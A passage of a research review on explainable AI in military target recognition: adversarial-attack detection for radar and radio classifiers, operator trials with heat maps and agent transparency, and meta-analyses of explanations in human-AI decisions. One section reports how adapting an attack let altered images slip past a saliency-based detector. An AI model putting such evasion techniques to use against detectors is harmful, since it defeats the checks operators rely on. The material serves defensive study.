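H is entropy, which measures how evenly the percentages in an answer are spread over the classes. If every run gives 50% to "T72" and 50% to "BMP2", both terms are 1 bit and the uncertainty is zero, because the runs all give the same answer even though the image is ambiguous. If half the runs give 100% to "T72" and the other half give 100% to "BMP2", the uncertainty is 1 bit. High values suggest that the image is unlike the training data, as attacked images often are.

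At a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of clean images, the method caught 66% to 86% of attacked ones. At 20% false alarms, it caught 81% to 92%. If 10 of every 1,000 images were attacked, the 10% setting would catch seven to nine of them and raise about 99 false alarms. The false alarm rate would probably be higher in unfamiliar terrain, because all the clean images came from the MSTAR test set and a new scene can also raise uncertainty.

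After an alarm, the software marks the most important pixels to help the operator find the scatterers. The table shows the share of scatterers that the marked pixels covered, as a range across three networks:

| Scatterers per image | 10 pixels marked | 50 pixels marked | 100 pixels marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 54.7–73.6% | 81.3–90.7% | 88.7–94.4% |
| Two | 33.5–50.5% | 63.9–77.9% | 77.3–86.3% |
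| Three | 23.5–36.3% | 54.9–67.0% | 68.9–79.6% |

Overall, maps of 50 pixels covered 54.9% to 90.7% of the scatterers, and maps of 10 pixels covered 23.5% to 73.6%. These figures don't show how many of the marked pixels fell outside the scatterers. With 50 pixels marked and at most three scatterers, many of the marked pixels could be ordinary parts of the vehicle.

The maps come from a version of guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests, so they may highlight scatterers partly because scatterers are bright and sharp-edged. Ye and colleagues could have tested this by comparing the maps with the 50 brightest pixels, but they don't report doing so. They acknowledge that the maps can't locate an attack that spreads faint noise over the whole image.

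For radio signals, *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* uses explanations to repair the classifier's input. One network detects whether a signal has been attacked. The software then calculates Shapley values for 330 attacked signals whose modulation it already knows, and finds which of the 128 time positions most reduce the score for the correct answer. It removes those positions from every attacked signal and retrains the classifier on what remains. Against one type of attack, accuracy rose by about 15, 38, 49 and 51 percentage points at four increasing attack strengths. Retraining without removing the positions helped less, so the explanations contributed to the improvement.

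Those 330 signals would be difficult to get because they must have been altered by the same attack as the unknown ones. The enemy would have to interfere with transmissions whose modulation the defenders already knew. Using 40 signals instead of 330 lowered accuracy by about nine points against the strongest attack, but left it almost unchanged against weaker ones. All the signals were simulated, and those used to test the defence had little noise.

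Neither the radar study nor the radio study tested an attacker who knew of the defence and adapted to it, which made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They tried a detector that compares the classifier's answers before and after slightly blurring a photograph, and it caught about 99% of images altered to produce a wrong label and a convincing map. After they adapted the attack, the detector caught 16.5% of the images aimed at one saliency method and 3.4% of those aimed at another, and the maps looked about as convincing as before.

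## What happened when military operators were given explanations?

An explanation can be faithful to the classifier and hard to manipulate, and still not help the person who reads it. Only experiments with people can show whether it helps, and few researchers have published any with military operators. Heat maps did not help the mine hunters in the trial closest to real target recognition. Explanations did better in experiments where a computer agent suggested routes or identified ships, but most participants were recruited from universities or were civilian staff.

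### Heat maps for mine hunters

*AI Explainability and Acceptance* and its conference version, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, describe the same French trial. The images came from synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes gathered along a path, much as SAR does with radar. The researchers applied several post hoc methods to neural networks that classify these images and compared the heat maps. Operators then classified images with different levels of help, from none to the classifier's answer with a heat map. The researchers recorded correct classifications, false alarms, response times and the operators' opinions.

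The heat maps did not improve the operators' classifications, and operators took longer to respond. Half of them still saw some use in the heat maps. Researchers in DARPA's XAI program had reached similar conclusions about users' preference for explanations and the effort of using them.

The finding about time is firmer than the one about accuracy, because the trial may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. Any gain would plausibly be small, since the classifier was already nearly as good as a human expert. A heat map centred on the echo and its shadow also tells trained operators little, because they are already looking there.

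These results apply to heat maps. They don't show how mine hunters would do with similar past cases or named features.

### A threat estimate without reasons

The US Army is developing aided target recognition for soldiers on foot, who would see its output in a headset. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested one possible display in virtual reality with 36 active-duty soldiers. They excluded four for discomfort, very poor performance or incomplete data, and three whose eye-tracking data suggested drowsiness, which left 29 for analysis.

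In each trial, a figure in uniform walked briskly towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier had to decide from the camouflage whether the figure was friendly or enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. Software blended the two sides' patterns so that the camouflage was 51%, 65% or 100% one side's pattern.

In every condition, a box surrounded the figure, as it might in a real recognition system. In one condition soldiers saw only the box. In the others they also saw a threat estimate, from 0 for certainly friendly to 100 for certainly enemy, shown either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots, where an estimate of 33, for example, filled three. The estimate changed ten times a second and became steadier and more accurate as the figure approached, so an unsteady display indicated that the estimate was uncertain. The estimate came without reasons,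 so it is not an explanation in the usual sense, but uncertainty is one of the simplest kinds of information a system can give an operator about its answer.

Gardony and colleagues expected the estimate to reduce errors, and the dots to reduce them most. They found little evidence that either version changed the overall error rate. Soldiers were wrong 48% of the time with 51% camouflage and 27% of the time with fully clear camouflage. They also made more errors on figures that started far away (40%) than on those that started near (30%).

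The estimate did seem to change which errors they made. The table covers figures in fully clear camouflage and shows how often each answer was wrong:

| Display | "Enemy", near | "Friendly", near | "Enemy", far | "Friendly", far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 10% | 27% | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 5% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

With only the box, soldiers were cautious about saying "enemy", so that answer was wrong less often than "friendly". Gardony and colleagues attribute this to military training in avoiding friendly fire. When the estimate was on screen, soldiers remained cautious at close range but not at long range, where the share of "enemy" answers that referred to a friendly soldier rose from 18% with only the box to 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar. The researchers conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not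 see the target well.

The 39% is uncertain because the interval printed beside it, 1% to 22%, does not contain it. The interval is probably a copying mistake, since it also appears in the first row of the paper's table. The 39% also fits the paper's reported difference of zero between "enemy" and "friendly" errors in this condition. Even the correctly printed figures are imprecise, and the intervals for wrong "enemy" answers overlap, at 6% to 34% with the box only and 20% to 47% with the dots. The paper compares "enemy" with "friendly" answers under each display but does not directly compare the displays. The loss of caution is therefore worth following up, but the paper does not establish that friendly fire doubled.

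Time pressure may have contributed. The researchers awarded points to encourage quick decisions, and soldiers answered in 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 seconds in an earlier version of the experiment. A person walking briskly would have covered only five or six metres in that time, so soldiers judging a distant figure probably saw the estimate near its least accurate. The paper doesn't report how often the estimate favoured the correct answer when soldiers decided, so it's impossible to tell how much of their reliance was appropriate. A coding error delayed the distant figures by about a second, so the researchers dropped their analysis of response times.

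### RoboLeader and the convoy

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory study agent transparency, which is how much a computer agent shows its human supervisor about its plan, reasoning and uncertainty. In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed a model that divides this information into three levels: the agent's plan, the reasons for it, and the predicted outcome, including the likelihood of success.

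In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of having an agent give reasons for its suggestions. Sixty people from a university participant pool supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. Over three missions, an agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, of which 12 were right and six were wrong. Participants could catch the wrong ones by reading messages from a commander, which might report that a hazard on the original route had cleared. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation.

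One group saw only RoboLeader's suggestions. Another also saw the reason for each suggestion, and a third saw the reason and how many hours old the information was. Wright and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 60 new participants and a map that showed hazards on both the current route and the suggested alternative, instead of only on the current route. The explanations were also longer and showed how much weight RoboLeader gave to each hazard.

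| Shown with each suggestion | Wrong suggestions accepted, basic map | Wrong suggestions accepted, detailed map | Trust score, basic map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.25 of 6 | 1.00 of 6 | 58.6 |
| Reason | 1.14 of 6 | 0.90 of 6 | 54.4 |
| Reason and age of information | 2.65 of 6 | 1.50 of 6 | 61.6 |

With the basic map, people accepted almost two thirds fewer wrong suggestions when they were given reasons. Six of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions were in the group without reasons. The effect on the whole task was smaller. Out of 18 decisions, participants got 14.1 right without reasons and 15.7 with them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Accepting every suggestion would have produced 12 right decisions.

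Participants who also saw the age of the information lost most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail created ambiguity. A four-hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog has since cleared or thickened, and the participants had no rule for weighing the report's age. A developer might well add a timestamp to a real display, assuming that more context can only help.

The group that made the best decisions had the lowest trust scores, though only its difference from the group that saw the age of the information was statistically significant. The group that saw the age of the information had the highest trust scores, so a buyer who relied on the trust questionnaire would have chosen that display over the one that went with the best decisions.

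In the second experiment, giving people reasons had no significant effect when they had the detailed map, because people without reasons already accepted only one wrong suggestion in six. Showing people the hazards on both routes seems to have helped at least as much as explaining the agent's suggestion, although this compares separate groups of participants.

In both experiments, participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, and the simulation then paused until they decided. Unlike operators in combat, they never had to weigh a reason while the convoy kept moving.

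### Identifying ships

A master's project at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group comes closer to target recognition. In *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017), 27 staff labelled vessels on a simulated radar screen as friendly, neutral or suspect. They were civilians with little or no experience of identifying ships, and most could program.

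An agent used data from a drone's camera, radar and electronic sensors to recommend a label for each vessel. The simplest display used coloured symbols to show whether the vessel's appearance, movement and transmissions suggested a threat. A fuller display added written reasons, and the fullest also added predictions. Every participant used all three displays and judged 20 scored vessels with each. The agent was wrong about six of the 20 because it lacked data from the ship's own radar and from the Automatic Identification System, through which vessels broadcast their name and type. The participants could see that data on the same screen.

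| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations corrected | Time to correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 83.9% | 82.7% | 25.6 s |
| Colours and reasons | 93.7% | 75.9% | 33.1 s |
| Colours, reasons and predictions | 97.6% | 81.5% | 33.0 s |

Participants correctly identified an average of 16.7 of the 20 vessels with the colours and 18.6 with the fullest display, and reported no extra workload. All of the improvement came from accepting correct recommendations more often, so the explanations reduced what the report calls underreliance. They did not reduce overreliance, because participants got no better at correcting wrong recommendations. Correcting them also took about seven seconds longer.

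Chan used signal detection theory, a method that separates how well people distinguish two cases from how readily they give a particular answer, to look at this more closely. Let H be the share of right recommendations that people accept and F the share of wrong ones they accept. The two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F), c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve. A higher d′ means that people distinguish right from wrong recommendations better, and a lower c means that they accept more readily.

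From the simplest display to the fullest, d′ rose from 1.99 to 2.66 and c fell from about zero to −0.34. Participants became better at telling the agent's right recommendations from its wrong ones, but they also became more inclined to agree with it. The two changes roughly cancelled out for wrong recommendations, of which participants accepted 14% when they saw only the colours and 15% with the fullest display. If only d′ had changed, the formulas suggest that they would have accepted about 9% with the fullest display.

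The experiment had no condition in which participants worked without the agent or saw its label with no explanation. The coloured symbols already gave part of the agent's reasoning, so the results show the value of adding text to a simple explanation, but not whether having an explanation is better than having none.

Earlier experiments gave somewhat better results. Chan describes one by Helldin (2014) in which participants from the defence sector classified targets without help, with a system's proposed answer, or with the answer and its reasoning. More transparency improved performance whether the system was right or wrong, but it also increased decision time and workload. The display with reasoning contained far more information than the others, and participants said more training would have made them faster and better.

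In the Army Research Laboratory's IMPACT experiments, people directed several uncrewed vehicles with help from an agent. According to Chan, Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2016) both found that people made better decisions when the agent was more transparent, whether its advice was right or wrong. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

Showing uncertainty may have a different effect in target identification. Chan cites work by Riveiro and colleagues (2014) in which people who saw uncertainty information were more likely to label a target "suspect", perhaps because they were considering the worst case. That would fit the virtual-reality study, where soldiers became less cautious about saying "enemy", though the displays differed.

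### Why agent transparency helped more often

In the convoy and ship experiments, people could check the explanation against other information. RoboLeader gave a hazard as its reason, and the commander's messages could show that the hazard was gone. The ship-identification agent made mistakes only because it lacked data that the participants had. If its reasons described an ordinary merchant vessel but radar showed it behaving suspiciously, the participant knew what the agent had missed. By contrast, a mine hunter looking at a heat map has the same sonar image as the classifier and often has no second source to check it against.

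The explanations in these experiments were also reliable. In the ship-identification task, Chan designed the agent's analysis to be accurate every time, so only its final recommendation could be wrong. RoboLeader's messages were scripted too. Unlike an operator looking at a saliency map, participants never had to ask whether the stated reason was the real one.

Some of the benefit may have come from the facts in the explanations rather than from insight into the agent. As Chan acknowledges, a sentence about a vessel's speed and course helps someone identify the vessel even if they ignore the agent's recommendation. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give one group the same facts without a recommendation. The convoy experiments come closest to such a test, but with the detailed map there was almost nothing left for the reasons to improve.

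These points suggest that explanations in target recognition might work better when they give the operator something specific to check. An operator can look for a "launch tube on an elevating frame" in a drone video or ask another unit to confirm it. A red patch on a radar image gives the operator much less to check. But in the convoy and ship experiments, the agents' reasons were true by design, and developers can't yet guarantee that for the written reasons of a vision-language model.

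### Camouflage and intelligence analysis

In *From Transparency to Agency*, a University of Oklahoma doctoral dissertation, Hogue studied software that finds camouflaged objects in images. In an experiment, 150 people used either an interactive system with explanations, called MURDOC, or a baseline system called FACE. After the detection tasks, Hogue assessed how well they understood the system, how much they trusted it, how usable it was and how interactive it felt.

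The participants found MURDOC more interactive and engaging than the baseline, but they did not understand it significantly better, and their trust rose only modestly. They generally understood what the software could do but were only moderately willing to rely on it. If they already understood the baseline well, explanations had little room to improve their understanding. Their caution may have been sensible, depending on how often the software was wrong.

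Hogue concludes that transparency alone does not produce appropriate trust and proposes giving users more control. In a prototype, the user can select a region of the image to search and adjust the software's sensitivity. An imagery analyst who suspects that a vehicle is hidden under trees could search there again with higher sensitivity. The second search would give the analyst new evidence, which a heat map doesn't, but it would also produce more false alarms. Hogue showed that the prototype works but left user testing for later research.

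Evidence on intelligence analysts is thinner still. *Trustable AI*, published by the maritime security group CIMSEC, describes a study in progress on trust in AI within naval intelligence. It lists factors that might affect trust, including how well people can understand what the AI is doing and why, how useful and reliable it is, how free it is from false alarms, and whether people can try it before adopting it. The study could show how much explanations matter to analysts' trust compared with the other factors, but it would not show whether analysts reached better conclusions.

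According to Chan's summary, Rovira and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment on assigning surveillance assets in which they showed people the contextual information behind an automated recommendation. This improved performance when the task was demanding but not when it was easy, which agrees with one of the lessons from DARPA's program. However, the task was to decide where to send the sensors, not to interpret what they recorded.

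### How close the experiments come to the job

The mine-hunting trial and the virtual-reality study had the most expert participants, and neither found an overall gain in accuracy. The ship-identification study and the first convoy experiment found gains among novices. These results don't establish that explanations help novices more than experts, because the studies also used different kinds of explanation, and Helldin's defence participants did benefit from written reasoning. A fair test would give trained operators and novices the same images with the same explanations.

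Small samples limited what most of these studies could detect. Wright and colleagues had 20 people per group, enough to find medium-to-large effects but likely to miss small ones. Chan had only 27 participants, but each used every display, so differences in ability between people mattered less. Chan's study was limited more by having only six wrong recommendations per person with each display, which gave participants 162 chances per display to correct the agent. They corrected it about 134, 123 and 132 times, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

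Both experiments deliberately used error-prone agents. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time and the ship-identification agent 30% of the time. Chan chose the 30% rate because earlier research by Wickens and Dixon had found that people do worse with automation than without it when it is less than 70% reliable.

The convoy results show how much the error rate affects the measured benefit. With the basic map, reasons reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted from 54% to 19%. The share of right suggestions they rejected rose slightly, from 7.1% to 9.2%, a difference that may be due to chance. If those rates stayed the same for a more reliable agent, the number of correct decisions would change by

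(1 − r) × 35.2% − r × 2.1%,

where r is how often the agent is right. At 67% the gain is about ten correct decisions per hundred, at 90% it is under two, and above roughly 94% reasons would do slight harm. People would probably behave differently with a better agent, so these figures are only a guide, and they treat accepting a wrong suggestion as no worse than rejecting a right one.

Shaya's network collapsed on new scenes, so a classifier could plausibly be wrong a third of the time in unfamiliar terrain. Explanations may therefore be more useful than a 99% score on MSTAR would suggest. But the classifier's errors would differ from RoboLeader's, which were spread evenly over the missions and were all revealed by the commander's messages. A radar classifier in a new place might mislabel one vehicle after another for the same hidden reason, with nothing on the operator's screen to contradict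 it.

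## Do people decide better with explanations than with the AI's answer alone?

On average, explanations improve people's decisions slightly at most. In pooled civilian experiments, adding an explanation to an AI's answer improved accuracy by about one percentage point, and probably less in the most careful studies. The participants were mostly online volunteers judging loan applications, reviews and photographs, but there were thousands of them, so the estimate is much more precise than any from the trials with military operators.

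### Why the comparison must be with the answer alone

If people who see both the AI's answer and an explanation decide better than people who see neither, the answer alone may account for all of the improvement.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), by Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, including two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, tested the effect of explanations separately from the effect of the AI's answer. In the study, 300 online workers made 50 decisions each. Half judged from census records whether people had high incomes, and half judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Within each half, one group had no AI help, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third also saw a rule listing the details that were enough to produce that prediction.

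On the income task, both groups that saw AI predictions were more accurate than the group working alone, but adding an explanation made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, the three groups did not differ significantly. The AI was right about 69% of the time on that task and people working alone were right 64% of the time, so its predictions could not help them much. Alufaisan and colleagues note that without the group that saw only predictions, the income results would have supported a "reasonable but flawed inference" that explanations improve decisions.

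Of the 200 people who saw the AI's predictions, 14 were more accurate than the AI. Ten of them had seen only the prediction, and four had also seen the explanation. Military buyers should therefore be wary of a trial that compares operators using a supplier's classifier with explanations to operators working unaided, because any improvement could come from the classifier's predictions alone.

### What the pooled experiments show

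A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments score people in different ways, it converts each result to a standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

If scores follow a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen person with explanations beats a randomly chosen person without them with probability

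P = Φ(SMD / √2),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. An SMD of zero gives 50%.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the largest meta-analysis of this question. It covers 33 studies from 27 articles, all with decisions that were either right or wrong. The last column applies the formula above.

| Explained answers compared with | Participants | SMD | 95% interval | Chance that the explained user does better |
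|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64% |
| AI-only support | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 52.5% |
| AI-only support, studies at low risk of bias | Part of the above | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 51.4% |

In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With that spread, an SMD of 0.52 means nearly six more correct decisions per hundred, and an SMD of 0.09 means one more.

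Even that one extra decision is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poorly documented random assignment or from excluding participants afterwards. Compared with AI-only support, the SMD was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall SMD fell to 0.07, with an interval that included zero. The overall SMD stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 whichever single estimate was left out, so the result doesn't depend on any one of them.

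Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result in an earlier review of only nine articles, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found that explainable AI improved performance overall, but found no effect of explanations when they compared them with predictions alone. The later meta-analysis included three times as many articles, which made the estimate more precise but did not reveal a larger benefit.

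Haag also compared types of explanation, again against AI-only support:

| Type | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between explanation types were not statistically significant, so the table doesn't justify preferring feature attribution. Attribution has the clearest result partly because its interval is the narrowest. The categories are also broad. "Feature attribution" includes highlighted words in a review as well as saliency maps, and "counterfactuals" includes Alufaisan and colleagues' rules, which list what keeps an answer the same instead of what would change it.

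Two of the image studies that Haag describes support using examples as explanations. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) had people classify photographs of animals and objects, and similar training images helped more than attribution maps did. Humer and colleagues (2024) had people decide which mushrooms were safe to eat, and similar images again worked best. Two studies are too few to be conclusive, but these tasks are closer to target recognition than assessing loan applications is.

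### Whether the pair beats the better partner

An explanation might help a person catch the AI's errors, so that the two together do better than either alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

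Which partner was better made a large difference. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. One set of experiments in the review shows this with an AI that was 73% accurate on two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
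| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, training operators to read radar images may improve their use of a classifier more than adding a heat map would.

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review. The gain over people working alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. This evidence is weaker than Haag's because the results with and without explanations often came from different experiments.

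*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), an update by the same researchers carried out largely by AI agents, covers 420 papers on generative AI. It again found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. This time, the gains over people alone were significantly larger in experiments with explanations. That does not contradict Haag, because the comparison is with unaided people. Those experiments may also have used better AI or more suitable tasks, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

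Explanations may fail so often because study participants are rarely told the correct answer after each decision. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) reanalyzed the 2024 review and found that only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions with this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31, but when they had both, they did better by 0.30. With feedback, a person can learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers.

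The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study in the review gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Feedback alone is not enough, since Alufaisan and colleagues gave it after every decision and their explanations still didn't help. Operators may wait weeks to learn whether a target identified as a tank really was one, or never find out, so this kind of learning would mostly have to happen in training.

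### Two experiments with saliency maps

In one large experiment, saliency maps seemed to help people search for images. Vasu, Hu and colleagues tested 476 online workers in *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval*, a study funded by DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Each worker started with a photograph of an object, such as a fork, and searched an archive of about 123,000 photographs for others showing the same kind of object. The worker marked results as relevant or not, and the software used those marks to improve its ranking. Everyone did one search with saliency maps and another, for a different object, without them.

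The software made the maps by occlusion, which meant hiding part of each result and measuring how much less it then resembled the starting photograph. If the map for a supposed fork highlighted the plate, the worker could see that the software was matching the wrong thing and not mark the result as positive.

For objects that usually appear in cluttered scenes, workers found an average of 18.9 photographs with maps and 17.7 without, which Vasu and colleagues report as a 6.5% gain. For objects in uncluttered scenes, maps brought no gain. The evidence for the 6.5% gain is weak, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the maps had no effect. The researchers counted any result below 10% as significant, while most studies require 5%. They had also chosen the objects using a pilot study that suggested where maps would help.

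Workers may have found more photographs with maps only because they searched longer. In cluttered scenes, they spent 589 seconds on a search with maps and 441 seconds without, so they found about 1.9 photographs a minute with maps and 2.4 without. If the workers without maps had searched for another two and a half minutes, they might have found just as many.

Saliency maps did not help people learn how an object detector behaves. In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed 68 people street scenes and asked them to predict which vehicles a detector would find and what else it would mistake for a vehicle. The participants then studied 32 more scenes in which coloured boxes marked the detector's hits, misses and false alarms, and some participants also saw saliency maps. Afterwards, everyone made predictions about new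 scenes.

Both groups became better at predicting false alarms but not at telling hits from misses. The maps made no difference to either result, partly because saliency maps usually explain detections, so they highlight nothing on a vehicle that the detector missed. Qi and colleagues also found that people already looked at the features that mattered to the detector, so a map of those features gave them little new information.

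The participants made their final predictions without maps, so the experiment tested what they had learned from the maps, not whether a map helps with the image on the screen. The search experiment did test immediate use, and its workers could correct the software based on what they saw. An operator who can only accept or reject a label has fewer ways to use the same information.

### When an explanation could help

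*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes that these results are weak because an explanation helps with a single decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and most explanations don't. They describe how the AI reached its answer but don't show that the answer is right.

The standard example is an AI that determines whether a maze has a route to the exit. If it outputs only "yes", a person has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If it also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. This check can confirm the answer but not disprove it, because a bad route doesn't prove that no good one exists.

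A rough calculation shows how cheap the check has to be. Suppose that working out an answer takes S seconds, checking an explanation takes V seconds, and the AI is right with probability r. Someone who checks every explanation, and solves the problem only when the check fails, spends on average

V + (1 − r) × S.

Checking the classifier's answer saves time only if V < r × S, where V is the time the check takes, r is the share of answers that are right, and S is the time the operator needs unaided. If an operator needs 60 seconds to identify a vehicle unaided and the classifier is right 90% of the time, the check must take less than 54 seconds. Harder tasks take longer unaided, which leaves more time for checking. This fits the DARPA program's finding that explanations help only when the task is hard enough.

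The calculation assumes that right answers always pass the check and wrong ones always fail. Fok describes two exceptions. An AI can be right for the wrong reason, so a correct answer fails the check and the person has to start again. If that happened to half of the correct answers in the example, the limit would fall from 54 seconds to 27. An AI can also be wrong for a plausible reason, so the person saves time but accepts an error.

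People seem to weigh effort against reward when deciding whether to check an AI's answer. In five maze studies with 731 participants, the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers (Vasconcelos 2022, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*).

Fok also sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and a confidence score. However, the outcomes were already known when Fok classified the explanations, which made it easier to find a rule that fit. The five successes also come from mazes and question answering, where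 a person can recognise a correct answer when shown the evidence.

In target recognition, operators could make a similar check using reference images, constellation diagrams or named parts such as a launch tube. A heat map shows which part of the image the classifier relied on, but the operator still has to decide whether that part belongs to a tank.

Fok also concludes that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for one isolated decision, which is in tension with the effort researchers put into faithfulness. If a vision-language model's explanation includes a launch tube that had no influence on the model's label, the operator can still look for the tube and learn something from whether they find it. A tester predicting how the classifier will behave in new terrain can't use such a check in place of a faithful explanation.

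### From online volunteers to trained operators

Online workers differ from military operators in effort as well as skill. Alufaisan and colleagues paid workers $4 for a task that typically took 18 minutes, and 30 of the 300 did no better than guessing. Workers who left blank or meaningless comments about their strategy scored close to chance. People who barely read an explanation can't benefit from it, so studies like this may underestimate how much explanations would help an attentive operator.

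The reviews differ on how much the choice of participants matters. AutoAnalysis found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. The 2024 review found no significant difference between crowdworkers and others, or between experts and non-experts. Both results concern help from AI in general, so neither shows whether experts benefit more from explanations than non-experts do.

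Expertise could make explanations more useful or less. Checking an answer takes knowledge of the subject, so an imagery analyst can check a claim about a turret that an online volunteer would not understand. But experts may already know what the explanation tells them, as the mine hunters probably did. Haag describes two studies by Gombolay and colleagues (2024) on diagnosing neurological disorders, one with members of the public and one with medical participants. Explanations did not consistently improve accuracy.

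Trials with operators can't easily settle the question, because detecting an average effect this small takes very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.09, an experiment with separate groups would need about 1,900 people in each, probably more trained mine hunters than most navies have. With 20 people per group, it could reliably detect only an SMD of about 0.9, ten times Haag's estimate. An experiment would need fewer people if each operator worked both with and without explanations. Researchers would also be more likely to get a clear result if they tested explanations that let operators quickly verify the label, since those are the ones that could plausibly have a large effect.

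## Do explanations make people trust a wrong answer?

Explanations sometimes make people more willing to accept a wrong answer, most clearly when the explanation is fluent text they can't easily check. In other experiments explanations made little difference, and on easy decisions they helped people reject the AI's errors. The average effect in the pooled civilian experiments was close to zero, but an average like that can occur when explanations help in some cases and hurt in others.

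### How a flat average can hide more accepted errors

Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire, and reliance is how often they follow the machine. Neither measures whether they are right to follow it. In the first convoy experiment, for example, the group that made the best decisions reported the lowest trust.

Suppose operators judge 100 labels, of which the classifier got 80 right. These numbers are invented:

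| | Label alone | Label with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (of 80) | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| All labels accepted | 68 | 80 |
| Appropriate decisions | 72 | 72 |

With the explanation, operators accepted six more wrong labels. If those were buses labelled as trucks, the explanation did serious harm, but readers of a study that reported only the last row would conclude that it had no effect.

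### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues measured how readily future officers accept wrong advice. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, of 529 invited from a compulsory course. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had to judge by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to look.

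In most rounds, participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation supposedly came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested on the task or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right. In the other rounds, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

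The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check it:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages in the last two rows are shares of all these trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, according to a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of AI.

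Kahn and colleagues call the result in the last row algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The figures probably don't support that conclusion. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. The 516 trials seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet, because 516 is close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). A cadet who was right from the start, and stayed right when the algorithm agreed, would then count as having rejected correct advice.

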